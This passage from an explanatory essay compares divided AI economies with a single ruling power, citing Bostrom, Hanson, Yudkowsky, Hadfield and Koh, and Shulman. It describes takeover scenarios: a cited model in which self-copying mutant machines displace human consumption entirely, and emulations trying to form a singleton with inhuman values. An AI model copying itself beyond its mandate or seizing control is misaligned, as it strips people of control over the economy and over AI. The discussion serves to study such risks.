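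The rules that keep an economy divided also have to survive crises. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading probably helped to wipe out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hadfield and Koh worry that copies of one AI system would all make the same mistake at once. If four models each ran a quarter of the economy, and each had a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, there would be about a 4% chance every year that at least a quarter of the economy would fail. If 1,000 unrelated systems did the same work, about ten would fail in a typical year, and it would be almost impossible for 250 to fail in the same year.

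Faster growth could bring crises closer together. An economy that doubled every month would double 36 times in three years, while one that doubled every 30 years would take about a thousand years to do the same. If each doubling still brought as many dangerous inventions and disputes as before, the faster economy's institutions would have to withstand about a thousand years' worth of them in three years.

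Better institutions could also concentrate power. Hadfield and Koh think AI agents will need registration and records of past conduct so that others can trust them, and perhaps the ability to own assets that a court can seize. But if a single registry could exclude any agent from all trade, whoever controlled it might be able to dictate to everyone.

The limit on mergers looks like the weakest of these protections. Easy copying could keep the economy competitive and good defences could prevent conquest, but neither would stop powers from uniting voluntarily.

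### Competition and the good life

A divided order could last for a very long time and still be terrible. Bostrom describes how in the chapter on multipolar outcomes in *Superintelligence*. People who owned only their labour could become unable to support themselves. Owners of capital might become very rich, but most of the population would be digital minds that copied themselves until they could barely afford to run. Competition would then select for whatever helped them to earn and reproduce, and might remove play, friendship and curiosity. It might even remove consciousness, leaving what Bostrom calls "a Disneyland without children", if unconscious programs worked more cheaply than conscious minds.

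How quickly selection would remove such things depends on whether minds live on wages or property. An em that lives on wages can't spend 10% of them on music if they only just cover the cost of its hardware. A lineage that owns property can survive much longer. Suppose two lineages start at the same size and one grows 10% more slowly because it spends part of its income on music. After the faster lineage had doubled 44 times, enough to take humanity's energy use up to the Sun's entire output, the slower one would be about 800 billion times its original size, but its share of the total would have fallen from half to 4.5%. Lineages that spend on pleasures such as music can therefore survive selection through growth alone, at least until they compete for a fixed supply of energy.

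Machines that reproduce could also escape selection by customers. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which AI can make either goods for people or more AI. Some machines mutate and copy themselves faster than the others, and buyers can't tell them apart. The mutants eventually take over, the whole economy produces AI for AI, and human consumption falls to zero. The economy could stay completely divided throughout, because no single machine rules it. Buyers who could identify the mutants might prevent this takeover, which is one argument for testing and registering AI agents.

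Yudkowsky objects that a divided future would waste most of its resources. In *Singletons Rule OK*, his 2008 contribution to the debate with Hanson, he calls such a future a "vision of futility". The universe could be full of happy, safe minds, but rivals would use most of it to seize and defend resources.

A model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980 shows how large the waste could be. Rivals spend money to win a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If *n* equal rivals compete, together they spend

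(n − 1)/n

of what the prize is worth. Two rivals waste half of it, and ten waste nine-tenths. Governments spend far less than this today, because most of what they own is not open to seizure. Unclaimed stars would be much more like Tullock's prize, which is why races to colonize them could be so wasteful.

Hanson thinks property rights and trade can prevent most of this waste without a single ruler. This argument is strongest where several powers already respect one another's property. Where they do not, someone has to enforce the rules, and an enforcer that nobody could defeat would be a singleton. Hanson also denies that hard competition makes life worthless. He notes that farmers have long faced starvation if they could not grow enough food, and thinks most ems would find their lives worth living, partly because they need never suffer hunger or disease.

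Hanson worries less than Bostrom about unlimited change, although he accepts that it might take civilization somewhere its present members would dislike. He has said that a central power able to block such changes may be worth considering, but he does not think AI is the fundamental problem.

Bostrom suggests that a singleton could choose which kinds of minds evolution rewards, for example by taxing lineages that gave up everything for growth. It could also preserve a variety of societies within its borders, so that they could learn from each other's mistakes. But it might burden everyone with an expensive bureaucracy.

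Shulman thinks it plausible that emulations would try to form a singleton, if they could, before they spread into space. A singleton would end unrestrained competition among them, but it might have bad values, because competition could already have made the emulations' values quite inhuman by the time they formed it. He therefore suggests choosing and testing the first emulations carefully. The first emulations' values would also matter in a divided world, because billions of later minds might be copies of them.
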